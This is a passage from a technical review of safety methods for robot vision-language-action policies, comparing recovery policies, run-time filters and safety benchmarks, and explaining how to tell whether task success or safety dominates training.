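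### Rare unsafe states

The critic can learn where danger begins only from states that the robot has visited. As the policy becomes safer, the robot visits fewer states near that boundary, and the gate depends on those states. ShieldVLA's store of past attempts helps by keeping old accidents available for training. But it holds only 500,000 steps, about 3% of the household navigation training run and 2% of the fetch run, so early accidents eventually drop out. Tayal and Nambi acknowledge that when unsafe events are very rare, δ in effect has to be tuned by hand.

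*FAITH* deals with this by sometimes giving control of the robot to a policy trained only for safety, and storing what happens. Without this step, the share of safe runs on the simple boundary problem fell from 100% to an average of 84%, with large differences between training runs. On a simulated car task, it fell only from 100% to 98%.

More data of the usual kind may not be enough. Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning optimises an average over the states it samples, so a policy can do badly in an unusual state that it could have handled safely. Jang and Xiao (2026) note in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* that errors in a learned reachability value are not biased towards caution. When obstacles are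 arranged unusually, the critic can give an unsafe state a safe value, and the mistake can't be detected from its output. They instead train the value to approach the true safe region from the cautious side.

### Repeated runs and physical robots

Tayal and Nambi trained ShieldVLA three times in each environment. The standard deviation between runs was 3 to 5 points for safe success rate and 0.23 to 0.74 for cost. They report only one result for SafeVLA, so its variation is unknown. The two methods' costs differ by 7.7 on TurtleBot-Nav, far more than ShieldVLA's cost varied between runs. On household navigation they differ by 0.38, which is less than two standard deviations, and variation in SafeVLA's results could make that difference even less certain.

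A single run can make a safety method look much better or worse than it is. Li, Kim and Herbert ran an earlier reachability-based method five times on a simulated running task with a speed limit. Two of the five policies broke the limit at almost every step. The average cost of 391.7 and standard deviation of 536.3 are consistent with two runs having about 980 violations each and the other three having almost none.

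All five ShieldVLA environments are simulations, including those based on real TurtleBot and Franka robots. Tayal and Nambi expect that a physical robot would need a new calibration of the image scores and a new threshold. Both steps require examples of unsafe behaviour, and collecting these on a physical robot means staging accidents or waiting for them to happen. *FAITH* demonstrates its method on a physical humanoid, but does not measure how often the robot stayed safe in those demonstrations. Its method also uses a separate safety filter instead of a gate within one policy.

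## Safety in a separate policy or filter

With ShieldVLA's gate, task training and safety training still change the same network. Developers can separate the two most fully by giving safety its own parameters or by applying it only while the robot is running, so that task training cannot overwrite it. They can then train the task policy for reward alone or use a pretrained one with fixed weights.

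### A second policy that takes over

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, split the work between two policies. The task policy maximises reward and gets no safety penalty, while the recovery policy is trained only to reduce risk. A safety critic determines which one controls the robot. It estimates the discounted probability of a future violation:

Q_risk(s_t, a_t) = c_t + (1 − c_t) · γ_risk · E[ Q_risk(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) ].

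Here c_t is 1 if the state at step t is a violation and 0 otherwise. The factor 1 − c_t is there because a violation ends the attempt.

At every step, the task policy proposes an action. The robot carries it out if Q_risk is at most a threshold ε, and otherwise takes an action from the recovery policy. With γ_risk = 0.8 and ε = 0.3, for example, an action that makes a collision certain five steps later has a risk of 0.8⁵ = 0.33, so the recovery policy takes over. If the collision is six steps away, the risk is 0.26 and the task policy keeps control. Unlike ShieldVLA's gate, which checks the policy's average action, this rule checks the action actually proposed.

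The critic and the recovery policy first learn from recorded violations. For the navigation tasks, the researchers steered the robot into the nearest obstacle. For the task of pulling a block out from among others, they guided the gripper to the block and added random noise so it was likely to topple something. Both then keep learning alongside the task policy.

Handing control to the recovery policy complicates training the task policy. Suppose the task policy proposes reaching straight past the vase and the recovery policy pulls the arm back. If the training data recorded only the pull-back, the task policy would not learn what its proposal led to and might keep making it. Recovery RL therefore stores the proposed action together with what happened. In that data, reaching past the vase makes the arm go backwards, so the task policy learns to try another route. Without this relabelling,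 the robot rarely completed the task.

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five methods that train a single policy for both aims, including a fixed penalty and a multiplier. Four of the five used the same pretrained critic, so they mainly tested how best to use it. They scored each method by adding 1 to its number of successes and 1 to its number of violations during training, then dividing the first by the second. Across six simulated tasks, with ten runs per method, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method. They also tested the methods on a physical surgical robot, which had to move its tip to within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles. Over three runs per method, Recovery RL scored about three times as high as the next best method.

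This ratio rewards avoiding violations more than completing tasks. A robot with 10 successes and no violations would score 11, while one with 100 successes and 19 violations would score about 5. On the block task, though, the best version of Recovery RL had both the most successes and the fewest violations.

That version's recovery policy planned ahead using a learned model of how objects move. A version without such a model did much worse on the block tasks. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations occurred, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy had failed to prevent the violation. These experiments predate VLAs.

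### Adding safety to a frozen model

Developers can freeze a pretrained VLA and train a small addition to it, such as a residual policy. *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) describes a residual policy as a bounded correction, learned by reinforcement learning, that the robot adds to the frozen controller's action. The paper describes using residual policies to repair miscalibration and to learn contact-heavy tasks from less data. A residual policy trained on safety costs would leave the original task skills intact, but the bound would limit its protection. For example, a correction of at most 1 cm per step cannot stop a gripper that the base policy moves 3 cm per step towards a vase.

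Another option is an adapter, a small set of extra weights inside the frozen network. *CLEAR* (2026) trains a safety adapter for a language model only on unsafe prompts paired with safe responses. A separate gate scores the risk of each prompt, and the score sets how strongly the adapter affects the output, so the model answers ordinary prompts almost as it did without the adapter. The gate produces one score per prompt, but a robot would need a new score as the scene changed, because an instruction to fetch a cup does not indicate that a vase is in the way.

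*SafeLoop* (2026) tests a separate module that predicts short-term risk for a robot's frozen VLA. The module rolls the robot back before a hazard becomes irreversible, using a memory of the attempt. In simulation, it reduced hazardous events by about 82% across several VLAs while maintaining task success. On physical robots, the reduction averaged about 78% after the developers adapted only the risk predictor. But the VLA does not change, so it may repeat the same mistake after a rollback. The module also cannot undo damage such as a broken vase.

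### Correcting each action

AEGIS, the method in *VLSA*, changes the VLA's action just before the robot carries it out. It uses a control barrier function, a function h(x) that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, together with a limit on how fast h may fall. For AEGIS, h is a distance between the gripper and an obstacle. At each step it solves

u_safe = argmin_u |u − u_VLA|² subject to dh/dt ≥ −10h.

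The filter chooses the action closest to the VLA's own that does not move the gripper toward the obstacle too fast. The allowed approach speed falls as the gripper gets nearer and reaches zero at contact, so a robot that starts in a safe state stays in one.

Suppose the gripper is 2 cm from a vase directly ahead, and the VLA commands 0.5 m/s forwards and 0.1 m/s sideways. The constraint limits the approach speed to 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 m/s, so the correction reduces the forward speed to 0.2 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. If the VLA commanded only forward movement, the gripper would slow down and stop in front of the vase, because the correction makes the action safe but does not plan a detour.

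To calculate h, AEGIS has to find the obstacle:

1. A vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at the camera image and names the single most critical obstacle.
2. An object detector locates it in the image, and two depth views turn that region into a cloud of points in space.
3. The software removes outlying points and encloses the rest in the smallest possible ellipsoid. A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper.

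*VLSA* proves that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if AEGIS has identified the obstacle correctly and the two ellipsoids fully enclose the gripper and the obstacle. The proof does not cover the rest of the arm or any other object. The software discards the farthest 20% of the obstacle's points before fitting the ellipsoid, which may leave part of the obstacle outside it. The developers list this kind of filtering and misidentified obstacles among the causes of the remaining collisions.

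### Opposite results on SafeLIBERO

AEGIS improved both safety and task success in its developers' experiments, but it lowered task success in *SafeDojo*'s rerun. The developers' figures cover both obstacle levels of SafeLIBERO, while the rerun's cover only Level I. All figures are percentages.

| Experiment | Policy | Collision-free | Success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *VLSA* | π0.5 alone | 17.1 | 57.8 | at most 17.1 |
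| *VLSA* | π0.5 with AEGIS | 68.9 | 67.5 | at least 36.4 |
| *SafeDojo* | OpenVLA-OFT alone | 63.9 | 52.12 | 39.00 |
| *SafeDojo* | OpenVLA-OFT with AEGIS | 81.5 | 32.38 | 28.50 |

*VLSA* does not report safe success, but the other two columns imply that AEGIS at least doubled it in the developers' experiments. In the rerun, AEGIS still prevented collisions, but it reduced task success so much that safe success fell by more than 10 points.

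The starting policies probably explain part of the difference. The developers added AEGIS to π0.5, a VLA that hit something in 83% of attempts. According to *VLSA*, collisions often ruined the task, for example when a fallen obstacle hid the target, so preventing them also raised success. In the rerun, the policy had already learned from collision-free demonstrations and hit something in only 36% of attempts, so it had less to gain from a filter.

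This doesn't explain why success fell. On the task of putting a bowl on the stove, the policy succeeded safely in 80% of attempts without AEGIS and 36% with it, although 98% of attempts with AEGIS were free of collisions. The filter must have disrupted many attempts that would have succeeded safely without it, perhaps because it treated the wrong object as the obstacle or drew the ellipsoid so large that it blocked safe routes.

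Even a correct intervention can leave the robot in a position unfamiliar to the policy. *VLSA* reports that AEGIS sometimes lifted the gripper to heights that were rare in the VLA's training data, after which the VLA behaved erratically and failed the task. In the developers' own results, the success rate on the suite with the longest tasks fell from 54.3% to 46.3% when AEGIS could correct both position and rotation. A policy trained on a narrow set of careful demonstrations might be especially sensitive to unfamiliar positions.

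The rerun may also have allowed AEGIS fewer steps on the long tasks. Its attempts averaged exactly 500 steps on the two long tasks where it never succeeded, while SafeVLA's averaged up to 584 on the same suite. Success still drops from 54.5% to 38.8% when the long tasks are left out, so a shorter step limit cannot be the main cause. *SafeDojo* does not report its AEGIS settings, and poor calibration could also have contributed.

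The effect varied widely between tasks. AEGIS raised safe success from 62% to 82% when the robot had to put a bowl on a cabinet, but the share of collision-free attempts fell from 64% to 40% when it had to put orange juice in a basket. In *SafeDojo*'s trials on physical arms, the filtered policy succeeded safely in 8 of 50 attempts and the unfiltered one in 5, which is too few successes to show a difference. *VLSA* also describes physical trials but gives no success or collision rates for them.

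### Choosing actions by what they leave possible

A barrier function checks whether the next movement is safe, but a safe movement can still lead to a dead end. For example, a robot might reach into a gap between two vases without touching either, and then have no safe way to grasp the cup. Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, choose among a frozen VLA's possible actions according to what each allows next. In their ideal rule, the weight of action a is

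π(a | history) · exp(βR(a) − λC(a)) · Z(a).

R and C are the immediate reward and cost that can be predicted from the action, and β and λ are constant weights. Z measures how likely the same policy is to go on to finish the task safely, giving more weight to better outcomes. If β and λ are zero, Z is the probability of safe completion.

In one example, a policy weights four actions 16:8:2:1. The first action breaks a safety rule immediately and the second leads to a dead end. The policy finishes safely a quarter of the time after the third, and always after the fourth. Multiplying each weight by the probability of finishing safely gives 0, 0, 0.5 and 1. The action with the highest product is selected, which here is the one the policy was least likely to take.

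Calculating Z exactly would require simulating many futures before each action, so the practical method, VICS-G, uses a rough substitute based on recent events. VICS-G normally keeps the VLA's action. It intervenes mainly when that action would repeat a move that has just failed or caused a collision, or would end the task too early. When it intervenes, it compares the action with the VLA's 12 most likely ones, using a score that combines the VLA's own preference, a penalty for recent harm and failed retries, and a small term that stands in for Z.

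This last term has little influence. After one failed forward move, it lowers the odds of trying again, relative to turning, by a factor of about 1.4, while the penalty for failed retries lowers them by a factor of at least 4.5. When Nguyen and colleagues removed only the future term, they found no clear change in cost on any task. On navigation with a task-trained policy, including the term lowered success by 3 percentage points. The benefit of VICS-G therefore seems to come mostly from avoiding repeated mistakes, not from predicting dead ends.

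### Run-time correction after safety training

Nguyen and colleagues applied VICS-G to SafeVLA policies trained only for the task and to others also trained for safety, which shows whether run-time correction helps beyond safety training. They also tested RCD, a simpler method that applies nearly the same penalties at every step but has no future term. The table gives success rate and average cumulative cost.

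| Task | Training | Policy alone | With VICS-G | With RCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Task only | 0.780 / 7.965 | 0.755 / 3.385 | 0.675 / 0.930 |
| Navigation | Task and safety | 0.850 / 1.120 | 0.850 / 0.855 | 0.815 / 0.255 |
| Pick-up | Task only | 0.894 / 1.656 | 0.894 / 1.625 | 0.775 / 0.931 |
| Pick-up | Task and safety | 0.925 / 0.400 | 0.931 / 0.344 | 0.850 / 0.256 |
| Fetch | Task only | 0.488 / 15.052 | 0.512 / 10.779 | 0.308 / 2.965 |
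| Fetch | Task and safety | 0.570 / 3.465 | 0.558 / 3.006 | 0.366 / 1.744 |

Safety training improved the policies much more than VICS-G did. On every task, the safety-trained policy on its own had a lower cost and a higher success rate than the task-trained policy with VICS-G. Adding VICS-G to the safety-trained policies lowered average cost by a further 13–24% (0.06 to 0.46 per attempt), with success almost unchanged. The main comparison has no confidence intervals, and the researchers chose the method's settings using about a tenth of the test attempts, so the smallest gains are uncertain.

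RCD had the lowest cost everywhere but usually lost many successes, partly because its attempts often ended early. The exception was safety-trained navigation, where it removed 77% of the cost, lost only 7 successes in 200 attempts, and had attempts that were 10% shorter. On that task, RCD, the simpler correction, would be the better choice for a household that cares mainly about avoiding damage.

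Looking further ahead may help a little. In a separate test on fetch, a version called VICS-R simulated four futures for each of up to three actions, once per attempt. The safety-trained policy succeeded safely in 52 of 172 attempts, up from 48, but the difference could easily be chance. The total number of successes stayed the same.

### Reuse, sensing and the untrained partner

Separate modules are easy to reuse. Nguyen and colleagues used one configuration of VICS-G for all six combinations of task and training, and developers can add AEGIS to a new VLA without repeating the millions of training steps that SafeVLA needs. A barrier function also offers a clearer guarantee than a cost budget, because it applies to every step rather than to an average over attempts. VICS-G has no comparable guarantee. If its check accepts an action that leads to a dead end, it does not evaluate the alternatives.

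However, a separate module needs information that the VLA may not need. AEGIS needs depth measurements and calibrated cameras. VICS-G gets safety costs, collisions and the distance to the target from the simulator, so a physical robot would have to measure or estimate them. A policy trained with SafeVLA's method needs safety costs only during training.

The delay a safety module adds depends on how much it computes. AEGIS's correction takes 0.356 milliseconds, under 2% of each control cycle. That figure cannot include the vision-language model that identifies the obstacle, which would take far longer. *VLSA* leaves fast-moving obstacles to future work. VICS-R may have to simulate 12 futures before the robot can move, which also requires an accurate simulated copy of the scene.

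The frozen VLA also never learns to work with the corrections. It may keep steering towards a vase while the filter keeps stopping it, or fail to get back on course after the filter diverts it. VisionCBF, the run-time filter in Tayal and Nambi's comparison, also kept costs low but completed few household navigation attempts safely. *VLSA* proposes adding training data from the unfamiliar positions its filter puts the robot in.

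Recovery RL avoids much of this problem by training the task policy with the recovery policy active. The task policy then learns which proposed actions make no progress and finds routes that need no intervention. But this makes the two policies less independent, because the task policy learns while the recovery policy is usually preventing collisions, and the task reward contains no safety penalty. If a developer removed or replaced the recovery policy, the task policy might be unsafe on its own.

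## How to tell whether one objective dominates

Papers on safe fine-tuning often report a success rate and a separate measure of safety. Suppose a robot succeeds in 60% of attempts and avoids violations in 60%. Its safe success rate could then be anywhere from 20% to 60%:

| Pattern | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in every failure | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0% |
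| Safety unrelated to success | 36% | 24% | 24% | 16% |
| Safe in every success | 60% | 0% | 0% | 40% |

If p is the success rate and q the share of attempts without a violation, the rate of safe success lies between max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q). The robot in the first row finishes most of its tasks by breaking a rule, so it needs stronger safety training. The robot in the last row may only need to get better at the task, because all its violations happen in attempts that fail.

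The main SafeVLA results give success and cumulative cost separately, so readers can't tell how often the policy completed a task without a safety violation. Nguyen and colleagues later measured this for a safety-trained SafeVLA policy on the fetch task, with small disturbances to the robot's movements. The policy succeeded in 55.1% of attempts but succeeded safely in only 28.6%, so nearly half of its successes included at least one violation.

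### Robots that stay safe by doing little

A policy that never moves commits no safety violations. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this affects safety scores. Its benchmark has six families of household tasks, 200 tasks in all, for a simulated robot arm. Each task has safety rules written in a temporal logic, a notation for what must always hold and what must happen first. In the jar tasks, for example, the jar must never tip over or fall, and it must stay on the table until its lid is closed. A small program checks the rules against the simulator's state at every step. The attempt continues after a violation, so the benchmark records success and safety independently.

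An attempt counts as engaged once the arm touches an object that matters to the task. The overall violation rate is the share of attempts that are engaged multiplied by the violation rate among those attempts. The table shows three VLAs before and after fine-tuning on safe demonstrations. Some of the percentages are calculated from others that Peng and colleagues report.

| Policy | Engaged | Violations among engaged attempts | Violations among all attempts |
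|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 41% → 84% | 54% → 21% | 22.3% → 17.5% |
| π0 | 56% → 96% | 30% → 25% | 16.7% → 23.8% |
| SmolVLA | 33% → 89% | 51% → 42% | 16.8% → 37.3% |

Before fine-tuning, these policies avoided violations in 78–83% of attempts but completed fewer than 2% of them. In between half and four-fifths of the safe attempts, they never engaged with the task. After fine-tuning, π0 and SmolVLA committed violations more often overall, but less often in the attempts where they engaged with the task. The overall violation rate alone would suggest that fine-tuning had made them less safe.

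Measuring safety only among engaged attempts can still make an inactive robot look better than it is, because a robot that touches the target once and then stops counts as both engaged and safe.

Ending an attempt early also keeps cumulative cost low. Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which a robot has to find an apple. The unmodified policy failed with a cost of 23. With RCD, the simpler correction they used for comparison, the attempt ended before the robot had finished, with a cost of 3. With VICS-G, the robot reached the apple with a cost of 11.

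Cost per step helps to distinguish careful movement from short attempts, since both lower cumulative cost. On fetch with the task-trained policy, RCD cut cumulative cost by 80% and shortened the average attempt from 134 steps to 96. Cost per step fell by 73%, so shorter attempts explain only a small part of the reduction. But a robot that stands still until time runs out also has a low cost per step. Detecting this also requires a measure of activity, such as engagement or distance travelled.

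### Safer demonstrations without a safety objective

Peng and colleagues used behaviour cloning to fine-tune four VLAs on 8,000 demonstrations, 40 for each task. A motion planner generated the demonstrations, and the team discarded any that failed the task or broke a rule. Training had no cost signal, multiplier or safety critic, so the experiment changes the data and not the objective. This makes it a useful comparison for decoupled training, because it shows how much a policy can learn from careful examples alone.

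After fine-tuning, safe success rose from near zero to between 7.5% and 29.8%, depending on the model. The fine-tuned policies still broke a rule in 6–21% of their successes and 21–42% of their engaged attempts. In two task families, putting an object in a drawer and cleaning a container before pouring food into it, every policy's safe success rate stayed below 2%.

The experiments do not include a policy trained on the same number of unfiltered demonstrations, so some of the improvement may come from learning the tasks rather than from the safety filter. More demonstrations of the same kind did not solve the drawer tasks, where safe success stayed close to zero when the team trained π0.5 on 8, 20, 32 or 40 demonstrations per task. The team suggests adding near-failures and recoveries, which clean successes do not include.

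The results also show why the four outcomes need to be broken down by task type. The next table uses the fine-tuned policies' outcome counts under the standard test conditions. In the Clutter tasks, the robot retrieves an object from among tableware.

| Policy | Tasks | Successes with a violation | Failures with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | All | 12 of 191 (6%) | 93 of 409 (23%) |
| π0.5 | Without Clutter | 12 of 59 (20%) | 93 of 376 (25%) |
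| π0 | All | 30 of 192 (16%) | 113 of 408 (28%) |
| π0 | Without Clutter | 30 of 58 (52%) | 113 of 377 (30%) |

Most of π0's and π0.5's successes came from the Clutter tasks, where none of the seven policies tested broke a rule in 5,775 attempts. This makes both policies look much safer when they succeed than when they fail if all tasks are combined. Without the Clutter tasks, that difference nearly disappears for π0.5 and reverses for π0. The reversal is strongest in the tasks where a container must stay on the table until it has a lid on, where 9 of π0's 11 successes broke a rule, compared with 4 of its 79 failures. The robot probably completed the task by moving the container too early, a shortcut that a success-only score rewards.

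Peng and colleagues also ran three of the fine-tuned policies on a physical arm, with 30 attempts in each of twelve settings matched to the simulator. Simulated and physical results correlated at 0.91 for success and 0.88 for safe success, but only 0.09 for the violation rate. An operator judged safety in the physical trials, so the two violation rates are not strictly comparable. Still, a simulated violation rate alone seems to be a poor predictor of how often a real robot will break a rule.

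### What stopping at the first violation hides

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ends an attempt at the first safety violation and counts it as a failure, so its success rate includes only safe successes. This prevents a policy from scoring well by completing tasks unsafely, but the benchmark can't count unsafe successes because it stops the attempt before showing whether the robot would have finished.

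The benchmark has 75 simulated tasks in five groups, each with three levels of difficulty. Four groups test movement: grasping objects safely, working with a person, avoiding obstacles on a table, and avoiding a human hand that is holding something. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned eight VLAs on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations. Across the twelve combinations of movement group and difficulty level, π0.5, the best model overall, scored between 35.3% and 88.7%, while OpenVLA never exceeded 22%.

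The fifth group tests whether a model recognises an unsafe instruction from a single image, without moving a robot. One of the two models tested refused 80% of openly malicious instructions but only 20% of the most disguised ones. The other refused 56% and 36%.

The collision rate shows that many failures had little to do with unsafe movement. In the hardest tests with a human hand, π0.5 succeeded in 51.3% of attempts and collided in 10.0%, so about 39% failed for other reasons. When Cui and colleagues reviewed failed attempts, they often saw the robot halt, move back and forth until time ran out, or pick up the wrong object. Some of this looks like excessive caution, but the rates alone aren't enough to tell caution from incompetence.

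In another run of π0.5 with the obstacles removed from the table, the robot went straight to the target instead of repeating the detours in its demonstrations. The test was exploratory, but it is a good way to check whether safety training has made a robot cautious everywhere or only near hazards.

When the number of demonstrations per task increased from 50 to 500, success in the hardest human-hand tests rose from 48.9% to 51.3% and collisions fell from 12.7% to 10.0%. Cui and colleagues present this as an improvement in both performance and safety, but the 2.4-point gain in success could easily be chance, because the success rate had a standard deviation of 6.1 points across three seeds.

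### How often robots succeed unsafely

*SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2026) counts unsafe successes by letting attempts continue after a violation. In each of its 97 simulated tasks, the most direct way to reach the goal is unsafe, but a safe way exists. In one, the robot has to move a coffee can that is holding up a bottle. The hazard can arise before the robot moves the target, during the movement, or after the task is complete, so the simulation runs for another five seconds after a success.

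The team tested four robot policies without fine-tuning them on these tasks, running 30 attempts per task for each policy and prompt. The table combines the four policies' results under ordinary instructions. Its last two columns are calculated from the published success and violation rates.

| When the hazard arises | Success | Safe success | Successes with a violation | Failures with a violation |
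|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before moving the target | 30.5% | 3.8% | 87% | 94% |
| During the movement | 34.8% | 17.1% | 51% | 77% |
| After completion | 35.2% | 5.6% | 84% | 35% |
| All tasks | 33.7% | 9.8% | 71% | 69% |

About 71% of successes were unsafe. Every task was designed so that the direct route is unsafe, so this figure does not estimate how often a robot would cause harm in an ordinary home. People who reviewed 240 videos agreed with about 96% of the violations that the automatic safety checks had flagged.

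In the separate rows, failures were more dangerous than successes when the hazard arose during movement, but successes were far more dangerous when it arose at the end. A robot that never puts the object down has less opportunity to leave it in an unstable position. The bottom row hides both patterns because it combines the tasks. Successes and failures have almost the same violation rate there, so these policies wrongly appear to pass the test for behavioural independence.

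Luo and colleagues also tested whether safety instructions in the prompt help. A general request to act safely raised safe success only from 9.8% to 10.1%. A specific warning, such as telling the robot to relocate the bottle before moving the can, mostly made the robot complete fewer tasks. Success fell from 33.7% to 22.0%, and safe success fell from 9.8% to 5.9%. Violations after completion fell from 52% to 46%, but 83% of successes on those tasks were still unsafe.

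Instructions may work better if the policy has trained with them. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned three VLAs with the safety rules written into each instruction. In the jar tasks, this raised safety among engaged attempts by 11 to 13 percentage points compared with training without the rules. In tasks where the robot took objects from a stack, it helped one model slightly and made two worse. Stating a rule is therefore not a reliable substitute for training on a safety cost, although neither study compares the two directly.

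### A test for dominance

A reader can look for dominance in six kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Sign that the task dominates | Sign that safety dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, cost and multiplier during training | Reward rises while cost stays over budget | Reward stalls while cost is far below budget and the multiplier is still high |
| Results at several budgets | Cost barely falls as the budget tightens | A slightly tighter budget causes a steep drop in success |
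| The four outcomes, by type of task | Many unsafe successes | Many safe failures with little engagement |
| Cost per attempt and per step | Both stay high | Cost per attempt falls much more than cost per step |
| Impossible tasks and tasks without hazards | The robot keeps colliding when it cannot succeed | The robot stays hesitant when there is nothing to hit |
| Several training runs | Some runs end over budget | Some runs stop attempting the task |

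No single sign is conclusive. A policy that often fails safely may not have learned the task, for example, so it needs to be compared with a policy trained on reward alone from the same starting model. If the reward-only policy succeeds much more often and the safety-trained one rarely engages with the task, safety training is the more likely cause of the failures.

Results at several budgets are most informative when shown beside the budgets. Zhang and colleagues set three navigation budgets, which allowed about 5.8, 2.3 and 1.2 violations per attempt, and the finished policies averaged 5.9, 1.9 and 1.2. The policy with the loosest budget therefore used all of it, with almost no gain in success.

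"Several seeds" can mean different things. In the *ManiGuard* experiments, a seed changes only the random choices a finished policy makes, and in *SafeStage* it changes the scene. Neither kind of variation shows what would happen if the developers trained the policy again. Repeated training matters most for methods with an adjustable multiplier, because a small early difference can change both the penalty and everything the policy learns afterwards.

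A seventh item is a comparison with equally tuned fixed penalties, which tests whether decoupling was responsible for a good balance. If developers choose a separate budget for each task and try several settings, they should also give the fixed-penalty baseline a separate weight for each task and the same number of trial runs. Otherwise, any advantage from decoupling may only reflect the extra tuning.

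The next table lists evidence for each of the seven items, drawn from the three main papers on safety training for VLAs. Some entries only partly substitute for the item. A dash means that the evidence is unconfirmed, not that it is absent.

| Item | SafeVLA | SafeDojo | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | Success, cost and multiplier on navigation | Predicted cost of the selected policy | Final cost against each budget |
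| Several budgets | Three, on navigation | Four starting multipliers, on one task | Five gate thresholds, in one environment |
| Four outcomes | Cost distributions for successes and failures | Success, safe success and collision-free rates, which give all four | Safe success rate |
| Cost per attempt and per step | Cost per attempt | Collision-free rate and attempt length | Cost per attempt |
| Impossible tasks | Yes | – | – |
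| Several training runs | One result per method | – | Three for ShieldVLA, one result for SafeVLA |
| Tuned fixed penalties | Several constant weights; one weight for reward shaping | One constant weight, on one task | An adjustable penalty, in one environment |

SafeVLA has the broadest evidence on whether one objective dominates, including the only confirmed test on impossible tasks. Its main weakness is that it has no joint outcome table. Its cost distributions show how damage differs between successes and failures, but not directly how many successes were free of violations. SafeDojo is stronger here because its published rates for the easier SafeLIBERO level imply 53% safe successes, 11% unsafe successes, 20% safe failures and 16% unsafe failures. Its policy therefore fails safely more often than it succeeds unsafely. ShieldVLA's repeated runs give the best evidence of stability, but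 its safe success rate does not distinguish between unsafe successes, safe failures and unsafe failures.

A team can fill some of these gaps without training another policy. If it logs whether each attempt succeeded and how many violations occurred, it can report the four outcomes. If it also logs the number of steps, it can report violations per step. Repeated runs and tuned baselines take far more compute because each one requires training another policy.
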